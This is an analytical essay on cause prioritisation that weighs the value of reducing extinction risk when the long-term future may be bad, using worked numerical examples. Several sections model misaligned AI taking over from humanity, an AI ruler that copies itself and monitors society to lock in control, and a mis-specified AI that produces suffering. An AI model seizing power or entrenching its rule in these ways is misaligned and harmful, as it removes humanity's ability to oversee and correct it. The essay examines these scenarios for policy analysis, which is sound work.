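People usually assume that human extinction would leave an empty universe worth nothing. Brauner and Grosse-Holz question this, because the universe may already contain beings or things that people would care about if they knew more, and a surviving humanity could help them. They make a rough estimate from the viewpoint of someone who cares only about reducing what is bad. They put the chance that the universe is already full of things that matter at 20%, and suppose that altruists would in that case spend a quarter of their resources on relieving existing harm. They also assume that future agents spend 40 times as much on altruism as on its opposite. For every 100 units spent on one or the other, humanity's descendants would then remove about 5 units of harm and create 2.5.

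The 40 to 1 ratio is a guess, and the result depends on it. At about 21 to 1 the harm removed and the harm created are equal, and at 10 to 1 humanity's descendants create more than twice as much harm as they remove. The estimate also assumes that the side effects of all other spending cancel out, which pessimists deny.

The universe might not stay empty either. If humanity died out, another species could build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before Earth becomes uninhabitable, even though Greaves and MacAskill are surely right, in their defence of strong longtermism, that *Homo sapiens* has a minuscule chance of re-evolving. Forethought thinks such a civilisation is more likely than not if humans alone died out. It also gives about even odds that extraterrestrials would settle this region of space if nobody from Earth did. Together these guesses leave less than a one-in-four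 chance that neither happens, though anyone who doubts that there is a definite probability of the human future being good will doubt these numbers even more.

A replacement affects the value of human survival even if it is no better or worse than humanity. Suppose that if humanity went extinct, aliens would use half of the resources that humanity's descendants would have used, and would use them equally well. Human survival then adds only half as much value as it would if nobody replaced humanity, because the aliens would have produced the other half anyway. Likewise, if both civilisations would be equally bad, survival does only half as much harm.

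### Whether pessimists should change sides

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that the possibility of replacement should move pessimists more than optimists. They expect our values, after reflection, to depend partly on human culture and the human brain. A civilisation descended from us would therefore probably share more of them than one descended from ants or from life on another planet. Anyone who thinks the human future is bad should expect the alternative to have an even worse balance of good to bad, while an optimist could think the alternative is bad or just less good than the human future.

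Their derivation makes this precise. Let *V* and *D* be the amounts of value and disvalue in the human future. With probability *p*, another civilisation replaces humanity. The ratio of value to disvalue in its future is *r* times the human ratio, and its future contains *a* times as much value and disvalue in total, where *r* and *a* are both between 0 and 1. The expected value of what follows extinction is then

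*p* × *a* × (*V* + *D*) × (*rV*/*D* − 1) / (*rV*/*D* + 1).

If *D* is larger than *V*, this is negative whenever a replacement is possible and contains anything that matters. If *V* is larger, this can be positive or negative. The table uses invented figures, with *p* at 0.3, *r* at 0.5 and *a* at 1.

| Value and disvalue in the human future | Human future | What follows extinction | Preventing extinction |
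|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | −1 | −1.16 | +0.16 |
| 5 and 4 | +1 | −0.62 | +1.62 |
| 6.75 and 2.25 | +4.5 | +0.54 | +3.96 |

The pessimist in the top row now favours survival. The mild optimist favours it more strongly than before, and the strong optimist slightly less.

Critics reply that the result in the top row depends on the replacement being much worse than the human future. A pessimist should favour preventing extinction only if the replacement would be more than 1/*p* times as bad. With *p* at 0.3, that means more than 3.3 times as bad, and the table assumes 3.9. If the replacement contained only half as much of what matters, preventing extinction would be worth −0.42 to this pessimist. There are good reasons to expect it to contain less. A species that needs millions of years to evolve will start late and reach less of space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also concede that a civilisation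 with truly alien goals might produce little that we would either love or hate.

Forethought's guesses make the argument easier to support. If the chance of some replacement is 75%, the replacement has to be only about a third worse than the human future. But humanity is the only technological civilisation anyone has observed, and its record includes both a widening circle of moral concern and factory farming. Several readers of a draft of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's article expected their considered values not to depend on anything specifically human. If the replacement had the same ratio of good to bad as humanity, preventing extinction in the top row would be worth −0.7. So replacement gives pessimists a reason to be less opposed to human survival, but it probably isn't enough on its own to persuade most of them.

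### Why AI is different

Misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, changes this calculation because the replacement would already be here. An AI able to take over from humanity would have advanced technology from the start, so it would not need time to evolve and could reach about as much of space as humans could. With *p* and *a* both close to 1, a pessimist would prefer human survival even if the AI-led future were only slightly worse than the human one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that reducing the risk of extinction from misaligned AI is probably good even on the most sceptical moral view they consider, whereas reducing other extinction risks looks roughly neutral on that view.

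In comments on Hutchinson (2026), *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, MacAskill says he thinks that in essentially all cases where AI disempowers humanity, AI still spreads to the stars. In his view, AI safety is therefore about who guides the future rather than whether there is one. He sees a less than 1% chance that some event before 2100 stops Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars. He sees a more than 50% chance that some event before then meaningfully affects the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation, though he expects less of that effect to be predictable.

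He also thinks the human species has a more than 50% chance, and perhaps 80% or more, of surviving past 2100 if AI takes over. Sustaining all of present civilisation takes about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so keeping some people alive would take almost none of an AI's resources. It would be enough for a few AI systems to have a slight motive, such as concern, nostalgia, a promise made on the way to power, or scientific curiosity. One commenter replies that there are compelling arguments that extinction is the most likely result. Another expects a takeover to kill either under 5% of people or over 95%.

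That disagreement matters enormously to people alive today, but much less to the long-term part of the valuation. If an AI controls the future for a billion years, its goals determine nearly all the value of that future, whether or not a few million humans survive. An asteroid that killed everyone would perhaps leave our region of space empty, whereas an AI that did so would replace the human future with a different one.

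### The lock-in argument

Greaves and MacAskill use this difference to defend their case for longtermism against pessimism. They define a persistent state as one that the world can be expected to stay in for an extremely long time once it gets there. Human extinction and human survival are both persistent states. If the world could soon settle into either of two persistent states, and one is better, then raising the probability of the better one has effects that don't fade.

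Rule by a superintelligent AI could also be a persistent state. A ruling AI could copy itself, would not age, and could monitor every part of society. It might have seized power itself or inherited it from a dictator. In one scenario, an authoritarian country builds superintelligence first, uses AI police and an AI army to make rebellion impossible, and eventually passes control to an AI with the leader's goals. Either kind of ruler might want a huge population, since most ambitious projects need workers.

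In these scenarios, a long-lasting civilisation exists whatever anyone does, so AI safety and policy work changes how good it is. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that such work is worthwhile even if it is bad in expectation for civilisation to continue. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper likewise says that the case for strong longtermism holds under this kind of pessimism. But their argument does not support all their examples. They estimate that each $100 spent on NASA's search for dangerous asteroids added 500 million future lives in expectation. That spending did harm if those lives would be bad and nothing would replace them.

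The argument requires the human-led future to be better than the AI-led one, which is a weaker condition than the human-led future being good, but still a substantial one. The next table applies this condition to the running example of 10^16 future life-years, leaving out people alive now, and shows the value of cutting the probability of an AI takeover by 0.1 percentage points.

| Average welfare, human-led | Average welfare, AI-led | Value of the cut, in life-years |
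|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | −0.5 | +10^13 |
| −0.2 | −0.5 | +3×10^12 |
| −0.2 | 0, because nothing in it can feel | −2×10^12 |
| +0.5 | +0.6 | −10^12 |

Greaves and MacAskill have the second row in mind, where the human-led future is bad but preventing takeover is still a large gain. Their argument fails in the third row. If the ruling AI and its workers feel nothing, a takeover that kills everyone leaves an active civilisation with no welfare in it, which a pessimist would value the same as an empty universe. Greaves and MacAskill give reasons to think AI workers could have moral status, but nobody knows whether they would.

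The argument is stronger when the danger is a dictator. Futures under permanent tyranny and under decent government could both be full of people, so comparing them doesn't depend on what machines can feel, and few pessimists would be indifferent between them. But research that makes AI obey its owners could reduce the risk of an AI takeover while making it easier for an owner to seize power. Hutchinson has the impression that longtermists have shifted towards worrying about people seizing power. MacAskill reports a survey of 16 people at a summit on existential security in February 2026, which ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power just above misaligned AI as a priority. With so few respondents, the survey shows little more than that some specialists take both risks seriously.

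Pessimists also can't assume that every step towards alignment is an improvement. In the "near miss" described earlier, a small error turns an AI trained to care about suffering into one that produces it. Such an AI could be worse than one with random goals.

*Axiological Cluelessness* accepts that the lock-in argument is reasonably robust, but holds that if the long-term future has an expected value of zero or less, the only existential risks that remain astronomically important are those that threaten astronomical suffering. This claim about pessimists seems too strong. Suppose the human-led future averages −0.1 and the AI-led one −0.2, and neither involves suffering on the scale of an s-risk. Cutting the risk of takeover by 0.1 percentage points is still worth 10^12 life-years, because the small difference lasts so long.

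The limit makes more sense for someone who is completely ignorant about the distant future. If they value the human-led future at zero because of that ignorance, they should presumably value most AI-led futures at zero too, which leaves no difference in value between them. The exception is an AI-led future that is recognisably terrible. They might be able to recognise one because lock-in makes the future easier to predict. Nobody can say what a free society will value in a million years, but if an AI preserves a known tyrant's goals exactly, people already know a good deal about what it will do.

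Hutchinson is unsure whether anything could be locked in so firmly. She has a strong intuition that the effects of most actions fade over years or centuries, and she used to regard extinction as the one clear exception. AI might be a reason to doubt that intuition, because it could make rulers immortal, and dictatorships have often fallen when the dictator died. But new technology has also tended to upset existing balances of power, and advanced AI would bring a great deal of it. She adds that the effect of preventing extinction might not last either, because humanity could die out a few decades later. If lock-in held for only a tenth of the future, the figures in the table would shrink to about a tenth of their size, but their signs wouldn't change.

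### The worlds that need saving

This report has so far used a single expected value for the human future, regardless of which catastrophe is averted. *Which World Gets Saved* (Trammell 2018) points out that averting a catastrophe is evidence about the kind of world it threatened. If an effort to prevent nuclear war succeeds, nuclear war must have been a serious possibility, and the people in that world may be unusually prone to violence. Their future could therefore be worse than the average of the futures that seemed possible beforehand.

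Forethought gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. Flourishing, Forethought's measure of how good the future will be if humanity survives, is 19% in the well-run world and 1% in the badly run one, so the average is 10%. The risk of existential catastrophe is 2% in the well-run world and 38% in the badly run one.

Now suppose that someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Before anyone intervenes, the chance of a well-run world that is heading for catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, and the chance of a badly run one is 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.19. The saved world is therefore badly run with probability 0.19/0.20, or 95%. Its expected Flourishing is

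0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%.

Preventing a catastrophe is then worth only about a fifth of what the 10% average suggests. The worlds that would have survived without help, by contrast, are mostly well run, and their Flourishing averages about 12%.

Forethought mentions in a footnote that the value of the saved worlds could be negative even if the average over all worlds is positive, because worlds with a high risk of catastrophe may also have a higher risk of threats and astronomical suffering. The next table shows this with a small change to Forethought's example, lowering Flourishing in the badly run world and keeping all the other numbers fixed.

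| Flourishing if badly run | Average over both worlds | Average over the worlds saved |
|---|---|---|
| +1% | 10% | +1.9% |
| −1% | 9% | 0 |
| −3% | 8% | −1.9% |

At −1%, the future can be good in expectation even though preventing a catastrophe has no expected benefit. At −3%, the average is almost the same, but preventing a catastrophe does harm in expectation. An optimist therefore needs to show that the futures that happen only because someone prevented a catastrophe are also good on average, and these may be a small and unrepresentative group.

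The calculation assumes that an intervention prevents the same share of catastrophes in both worlds, but this might be false because a badly run world could be less likely to adopt a sensible safety policy. If a policy prevented half of the catastrophes in the well-run world but only one in twenty in the badly run one, about a third of the saved worlds would be well run. With Forethought's original figures, average Flourishing across all the saved worlds would be about 7%. So the discount depends on where a policy would work as well as where the danger is.

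The average value of the saved worlds also depends on which danger they are saved from. An asteroid is equally likely to hit a well-run world and a badly run one, so discovering one on a collision course is no evidence of how well humanity governs itself. If good government made no difference to the chance of deflecting it, the saved worlds would average the full 10%. War, engineered pandemics and reckless AI development depend much more on how people behave.

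Forethought also considers a reason the worlds saved from AI might be better than average. Nobody knows how much capability a given amount of computation can yield. If the limit is very high, AI could become dangerous faster, which raises the risk of a takeover. But the same computation could also produce more of whatever is valuable, so a world saved from takeover would have more to gain. Forethought finds this less convincing than the argument from badly run worlds, because it isn't clear how much a high limit would raise either the risk or the value, but calls the matter debatable.

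Saved worlds may also have shorter futures than others. Worlds with a high yearly risk are the most likely to need saving, and another catastrophe may soon follow. If the risk is a constant 1% each year, preventing one catastrophe adds about a century on average, not a billion years. A shorter future is less valuable if it is good and less harmful if it is bad, so the valuation moves closer to zero in both cases.

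For AI takeover, both halves of the difference have to be adjusted. A badly run world might have a poor future under human control, but the AI systems it built might also be worse, since careless or malicious people would have chosen their goals. Suppose Flourishing in the badly run world is −1%, and an AI takeover there would lead to a future worth −5%, while a takeover in the well-run world would lead to one worth zero. Preventing a takeover is then worth

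0.95 × (−1% + 5%) + 0.05 × 19% = 4.75%,

although the saved worlds themselves are worth nothing on average. If a takeover in the badly run world led instead to a future worth +1%, perhaps because the AI ruled better than the people it replaced, preventing takeovers would be worth −0.95%.

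## What to do when the sign is uncertain

Someone who can't tell whether the long-term future will be good still has to decide which policies to support and where to give money. They could try to keep humanity alive so that better-informed people can decide later. They could work on making the future better, which is worthwhile whether it would otherwise be good or bad. Or they could support AI safety for its near-term benefits.

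### Survive now and decide later

MacAskill pointed out in 2014 that extinction is permanent, but a surviving humanity can change course and could later let itself die out or, more realistically, greatly reduce its numbers. The benefit of leaving a decision to people who may later decide better is called option value.

Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and extinction is worth 0. If nobody can change course later, survival is worth nothing on average. If later generations could recognise every bad future and end it at the start, survival would be worth 0.5, because half of the futures would be worth +1 and the rest 0. If they could stop only 30% of the bad futures, it would be worth

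0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.15.

If later generations could stop none of the bad futures, the option would be worth nothing. Mistakes and delays also reduce its value. If they stopped 30% of the bad futures but also ended 10% of the good ones by mistake, survival would be worth 0.10. If they stopped the same 30% without mistakes, but only after half of the harm had happened, survival would be worth 0.075.

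If the long-term future is equally likely to be good or bad, the value of reducing extinction risk doesn't always shrink to the benefit to people now alive, because even a small chance of stopping a bad future matters when the future is large. In the running example of 10^16 life-years, stopping one bad future in a thousand adds 5×10^9 life-years to the value of a 0.1-percentage-point cut in extinction risk, which is about 12 times the benefit to everyone now alive.

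However, adding option value to an estimate of the future's expected value may count it twice. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that a perfect calculation of expected value would already include it. Someone who puts the odds of a good future at 50% after allowing for what later generations might fix can't add option value again.

A pessimist would ask how many bad futures later generations would have to prevent for survival to break even. The table keeps the values of good and bad futures at +1 and −1.

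| Probability of a good future | Value of survival with no later choice | Share of bad futures that later generations must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.1 | 18% |
| 40% | −0.2 | 33% |
| 30% | −0.4 | 57% |
| 20% | −0.6 | 75% |

### Why the worst futures are the hardest to stop

A section of a philosophy thesis, *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, argues that later generations would rarely stop a bad future. An option is usually valuable when nobody knows whether they will need it and losing it is irreversible. Human survival meets both conditions, but the people holding the option must also be able and willing to act on what they learn. A society that is wise, powerful and coordinated enough to end a bad future would seldom have created one. The futures people fear most come from societies that are powerful but unwise or divided.

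This connection can remove most of the option's value. Suppose half of all future societies would be willing and able to stop a bad future. If bad futures were equally common in both halves, these societies would stop half of them, and the option would be worth 0.25. If only 10% of these societies faced bad futures, compared with 90% of the others, they would stop one bad future in ten, and the option would be worth 0.05.

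Brauner and Grosse-Holz discuss the narrower option of not settling space. Future agents would need better values, a better understanding of what settlement would be like, or more willingness to act on moral reasons to make that choice better than we could. They might also have to resist strong economic pressure and make sure no group left anyway to carry it out. A little progress on each of these might not be enough.

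An example with invented numbers illustrates the problem. In it, there is a 50% chance that, after ideal reflection, we would give priority to preventing what is bad, and a 50% chance that the people in charge of the future will share our considered values rather than be indifferent to them.

| Our considered view | Indifferent people in charge | Good people in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to preventing what is bad | −100 | −10, or 0 if they decide not to settle |
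| Also values creating what is good | −5 | +100 |

If the two uncertainties are independent, the option raises the average from −3.75 to −1.25, a gain of 2.5. If the indifferent rulers also gave up settlement whenever it was bad, the average would be +25. Nearly all of the possible benefit therefore depends on the indifferent rulers, who have no reason to give up settlement.

In a fuller model, Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the option value at 0.07 when the 90% range for the value of the future runs from −0.9 to 0.9. If that range describes a bell curve centred on zero, the option would be worth about 0.22 if later generations always chose correctly whether humanity should continue, so the estimate is roughly a third of the maximum. The inputs are guesses, but an option value of 0.07 would make survival worthwhile for someone who otherwise valued the future at slightly below zero.

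Option value is strongest when bad futures result from honest mistakes. A well-meaning civilisation might discover that its digital workers suffer and redesign them, which would be far easier than choosing to die out. Being able to find and correct such mistakes may matter more than survival alone. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving and good and bad futures are equally likely, raising the share of bad futures that later generations stop from 30% to 30.1% is worth 4.5×10^12 life-years in the running example. This is three times the value of cutting extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points.

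### Work on how good the future is

Brauner and Grosse-Holz give two examples of work on trajectory changes (lasting changes in how well the future goes) that doesn't have survival as a main goal: persuading people to care about more kinds of beings, and AI safety research aimed at preventing the worst outcomes. They suggest this work would suit people who think preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness.

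A hypothetical policy cuts the chance of a terrible future by 0.1 percentage points and raises the chance of an ordinary future by the same amount. The terrible future has an average value of −1 per life-year, and both futures contain 10^16 life-years.

| Average of the ordinary future | Value of cutting extinction risk by 0.1 points | Value of cutting the risk of a terrible future by 0.1 points |
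|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +10^12 | +1.1×10^13 |
| −0.1 | −10^12 | +9×10^12 |

Preventing the terrible future is good in both rows, because that only requires the ordinary future to be better than −1. But a policy meant to prevent it might not reduce the risk, and could even raise it. For example, legal rights might protect digital minds from abuse, but they might also leave humans outnumbered and powerless.

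MacAskill and Trammell argue in the Forethought supplement that work on Flourishing is at least in the same range of priority as work on Surviving. They estimate that the problem of futures that fall short is around 100 times as large as that of not surviving. They also think it is 10 to 100 times as neglected, because most people want to avoid dying, but hardly anyone worries about how distant generations will use other solar systems. Their low estimate of its tractability roughly cancels out its neglectedness.

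Taken literally, these figures put Flourishing about 100 times ahead, or between 10 and 1,000 times at the extremes of both ranges. The more modest conclusion is sensible, because Forethought is least sure of the tractability figure and says that if the case for this work fails, tractability is probably the reason. The comparison also depends on Forethought's assumption that the future is good in expectation.

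One of their main worries is that superintelligence might arrive before work on better futures becomes an established field. AI safety and AI governance took many years to reach that point. They think the work looks comparatively better if human-level AI is at least three years away.

They answer doubts about tractability with the history of AI safety. In its early days there was almost nowhere to work or donate, and they were very sceptical themselves, but research and new organisations changed that. They suggest starting with small versions of the later problems that people can already debate, such as what values to give current AI systems, how AI affects public reasoning, and who owns resources mined from asteroids.

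This precedent shows that a neglected field can grow, but it is weaker evidence that the field's work will last. Researchers can test whether today's model follows instructions, but not whether a rule about asteroids will still matter in a million years. Efforts to improve the future last only if something preserves their effects, such as the lock-in discussed earlier, whereas extinction is permanent by itself.

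### Benefits that don't depend on the distant future

The case for AI safety can also rest on the interests of people now alive, as in Jones's main calculation. But counting only them doesn't always favour caution, as Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence showed. Barnett considers mainly present people in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) because he thinks nobody can predict effects over billions of years, and he concludes that AI should develop faster.

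He reasons that AI could bring rapid medical progress, so delaying it also means more deaths. He would accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. He says nearly a billion people who might have been saved would die in those ten years. That is up to 100 million deaths per year of delay, while each percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths. If AI would have saved all 100 million, a year's delay would have to lower the risk by more than about 1.25 points to be worthwhile.

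Barnett doubts that delay would lower the risk much, because aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer through widespread use. That comparison is less helpful for extinction, because those accidents left people alive to learn from them. His calculation also counts lives lost to delay, so it doesn't apply to research that makes AI safer without slowing it down.

Another reason to reduce extinction risk is that the same efforts also prevent smaller catastrophes. Pandemics and nuclear wars are far more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that preventing these smaller catastrophes adds about 50% to the long-term benefit of preventing extinction. Survivors of a catastrophe could build dangerous technology in a desperate race for resources, or crueller societies could replace today's relatively open ones. We can't be confident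 that recent social progress would resume, because nobody fully understands what caused it.

A pessimist might accept all of this and still not favour reducing the risk. If survival were worth −1 and the side effects +0.5, the total would be −0.5. Critics add that a catastrophe might make humanity less likely ever to settle space, which someone who expects settlement to spread suffering would count as a benefit. The same critics still think some of these catastrophes are worth preventing because of the danger to cooperation.

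Brauner and Grosse-Holz exclude misaligned AI from this argument because they think it is more likely to cause complete extinction than a catastrophe from which humanity recovers. The other side effect they describe, better cooperation, does apply to AI. Countries that trust each other are less likely to race to build AI carelessly, and the worst outcomes short of extinction probably involve war and arms races. Broad work on peace and coordination might therefore be among the best ways to improve the future. But someone who mainly wants more cooperation may do better to fund it directly, since a specialised project on extinction risk may do little to increase it.

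### Why pessimists argue against raising the risk

Suffering-focused writers give several reasons against trying to make extinction more likely, even if survival might be bad.

Most people want humanity to continue, so a group that tried to cause extinction would turn nearly everyone against it and discredit everyone who works to reduce suffering. It would also destroy the trust needed for cooperation, which is much more promising. People who want a large future and people who want to prevent suffering can agree on measures against torture, cruel dictatorships and the abuse of digital minds.

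Moral uncertainty is another reason for restraint. A pessimist may be wrong about the future or about how much suffering matters, and extinction is irreversible. In the earlier table, someone who thinks a good future is only 40% likely has no reason to prefer extinction if later generations can prevent a third of the bad futures.

Attempts to raise the risk of extinction would probably also make other catastrophes more likely. Most disasters that could kill everyone are more likely to leave survivors, so these attempts would mainly raise the risk of a damaged, hostile civilization that might then spread into space. If the disaster involved AI, the AI might build a worse future than humans would.

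These reasons all concern consequences, but ordinary morality also forbids killing people, whatever someone believes about the distant future. In an exchange recorded in *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025), a participant asked John Salter, who thinks the future looks bad on average, why he didn't work to raise extinction risk, since it would be odd for doing nothing to be best when so much was at stake. Salter answered that it would be hard to do without breaking good rules such as not lying and not killing. Michael St Jules added that a pessimist could argue publicly that reducing the risk is harmful or of doubtful value, which breaks no such rule. Pessimists can also work on improving the future, so doing nothing isn't their only alternative to raising the risk.

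### The 2025 debate

That exchange was part of a debate held from 17 to 23 March 2025 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Participants considered whether, on the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of "our" extinction than to increase the value of futures where "we" survive (EA Forum, *Existential Choices Debate Week*). "On the margin" meant where the next available person or donation would do the most good.

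In the statement, "our" referred to all intelligent life originating on Earth, including AI, so an AI that killed every human and built its own civilisation would not count as extinction. MacAskill warned that most AI safety work therefore counted as improving the future rather than preventing extinction. Someone could think that stopping AI from killing everyone was the top priority and still have to vote against the statement. One participant ignored the definition and voted in favour. Tremlett, who ran the discussion, considered changing it so that a takeover by AI with no moral value would count as extinction, but another participant objected that people would disagree about which AIs had value.

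The comments are more useful than the vote count because people on the same side often meant different things. Many who favoured preventing extinction did so because they doubted anyone could improve the distant future. Tremlett was sceptical that people could control the values of superintelligent AI. He was also uncomfortable about shaping the future beyond making sure it existed, because visions that would have seemed fine to him a century ago would probably seem bad now. Another participant replied that this also undermines the case for survival, since it suggests the future will look bad to us.

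Others were unsure whether the long-term future would be good. One thought it was probably good, "but not robustly so", and that improving it would be a safer bet, if anyone could do it. Another thought reducing existential risk was probably harmful but was unsure how to improve the future, and noted that researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk had raised similar doubts. David Mathers wrote that he had "no idea".

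A forum user called jackva criticised the debate itself, saying that few policies predictably reduce only the risk of extinction or only the risk of a bad future, and that publicly weighing extinction against other losses could alienate allies. The first criticism is fair for much work on AI, which may reduce both risks. It is less convincing for asteroid defence or research into the welfare of digital minds, each of which more clearly addresses only one of them.

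For a Forum debate on a related topic in March 2026, *Help me refine the Forum's choice debate topic* proposed the statement that, by default, a world where AI goes well for humans will also go well for other sentient beings. If that is false, even successful AI safety work could leave most future beings badly off.

### How to report the assumption

An analyst can't remove this uncertainty but can show how much the result depends on it. The analyst should state whether the valuation assumes a good future and why, and should report the result for people now alive separately from the total that includes the long-term future.

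In the earlier example based on Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion of AI safety spending cuts extinction risk by 0.001 percentage points. For people now alive, that is worth 4 million life-years, at $250 each. For the long-term future, suppose that nothing of value follows extinction and that the analyst thinks a good future is 90% likely. An average year contains 0.65 units of happiness and 0.15 of suffering in the good future, and these amounts are swapped in the bad one. With 10^16 future life-years, and happiness and suffering weighted equally, the long-term benefit is 4×10^10 life-years, and the cost falls to about 2.5 cents per life-year.

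The analyst should then report the break-even probability and the break-even suffering weight together, because each depends on the other and giving either alone can mislead. The table shows how one changes with the other. The weights apply only to the long-term future, and the benefit to present people is too small to change the rounded figures.

| Suffering weight | Good future, per year | Bad future, per year | Break-even probability of a good future | Long-term benefit at 90%, in life-years |
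|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 50% | +4×10^10 |
| 2 | +0.35 | −1.15 | 77% | +2×10^10 |
| 3 | +0.2 | −1.8 | 90% | 0 |
| 4 | +0.05 | −2.45 | 98% | −2×10^10 |
| 5 | −0.1 | −3.1 | None | −4×10^10 |

If the probability of a good future is 90%, the expected value of the future breaks even when suffering counts three times as much as happiness. A reader who weights the two equally therefore has a large safety margin. A reader who gives suffering a weight of 4 needs to be 98% sure of a good future. At a weight of 5, no probability is enough, because even the good future is bad on balance.

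The analyst should also say what would follow extinction, whether the forecast already includes later generations correcting their mistakes, and whether it describes the average future or only the futures that the policy would save. If the analyst has only a range for the probability, the report should give the result at both ends. A range of 60% to 95% with a suffering weight of 2 gives a long-term benefit from −2.5×10^10 to about +2.8×10^10 life-years. The report can still list the 4 million life-years for people now alive as a separate benefit, but not as the value of the whole policy.
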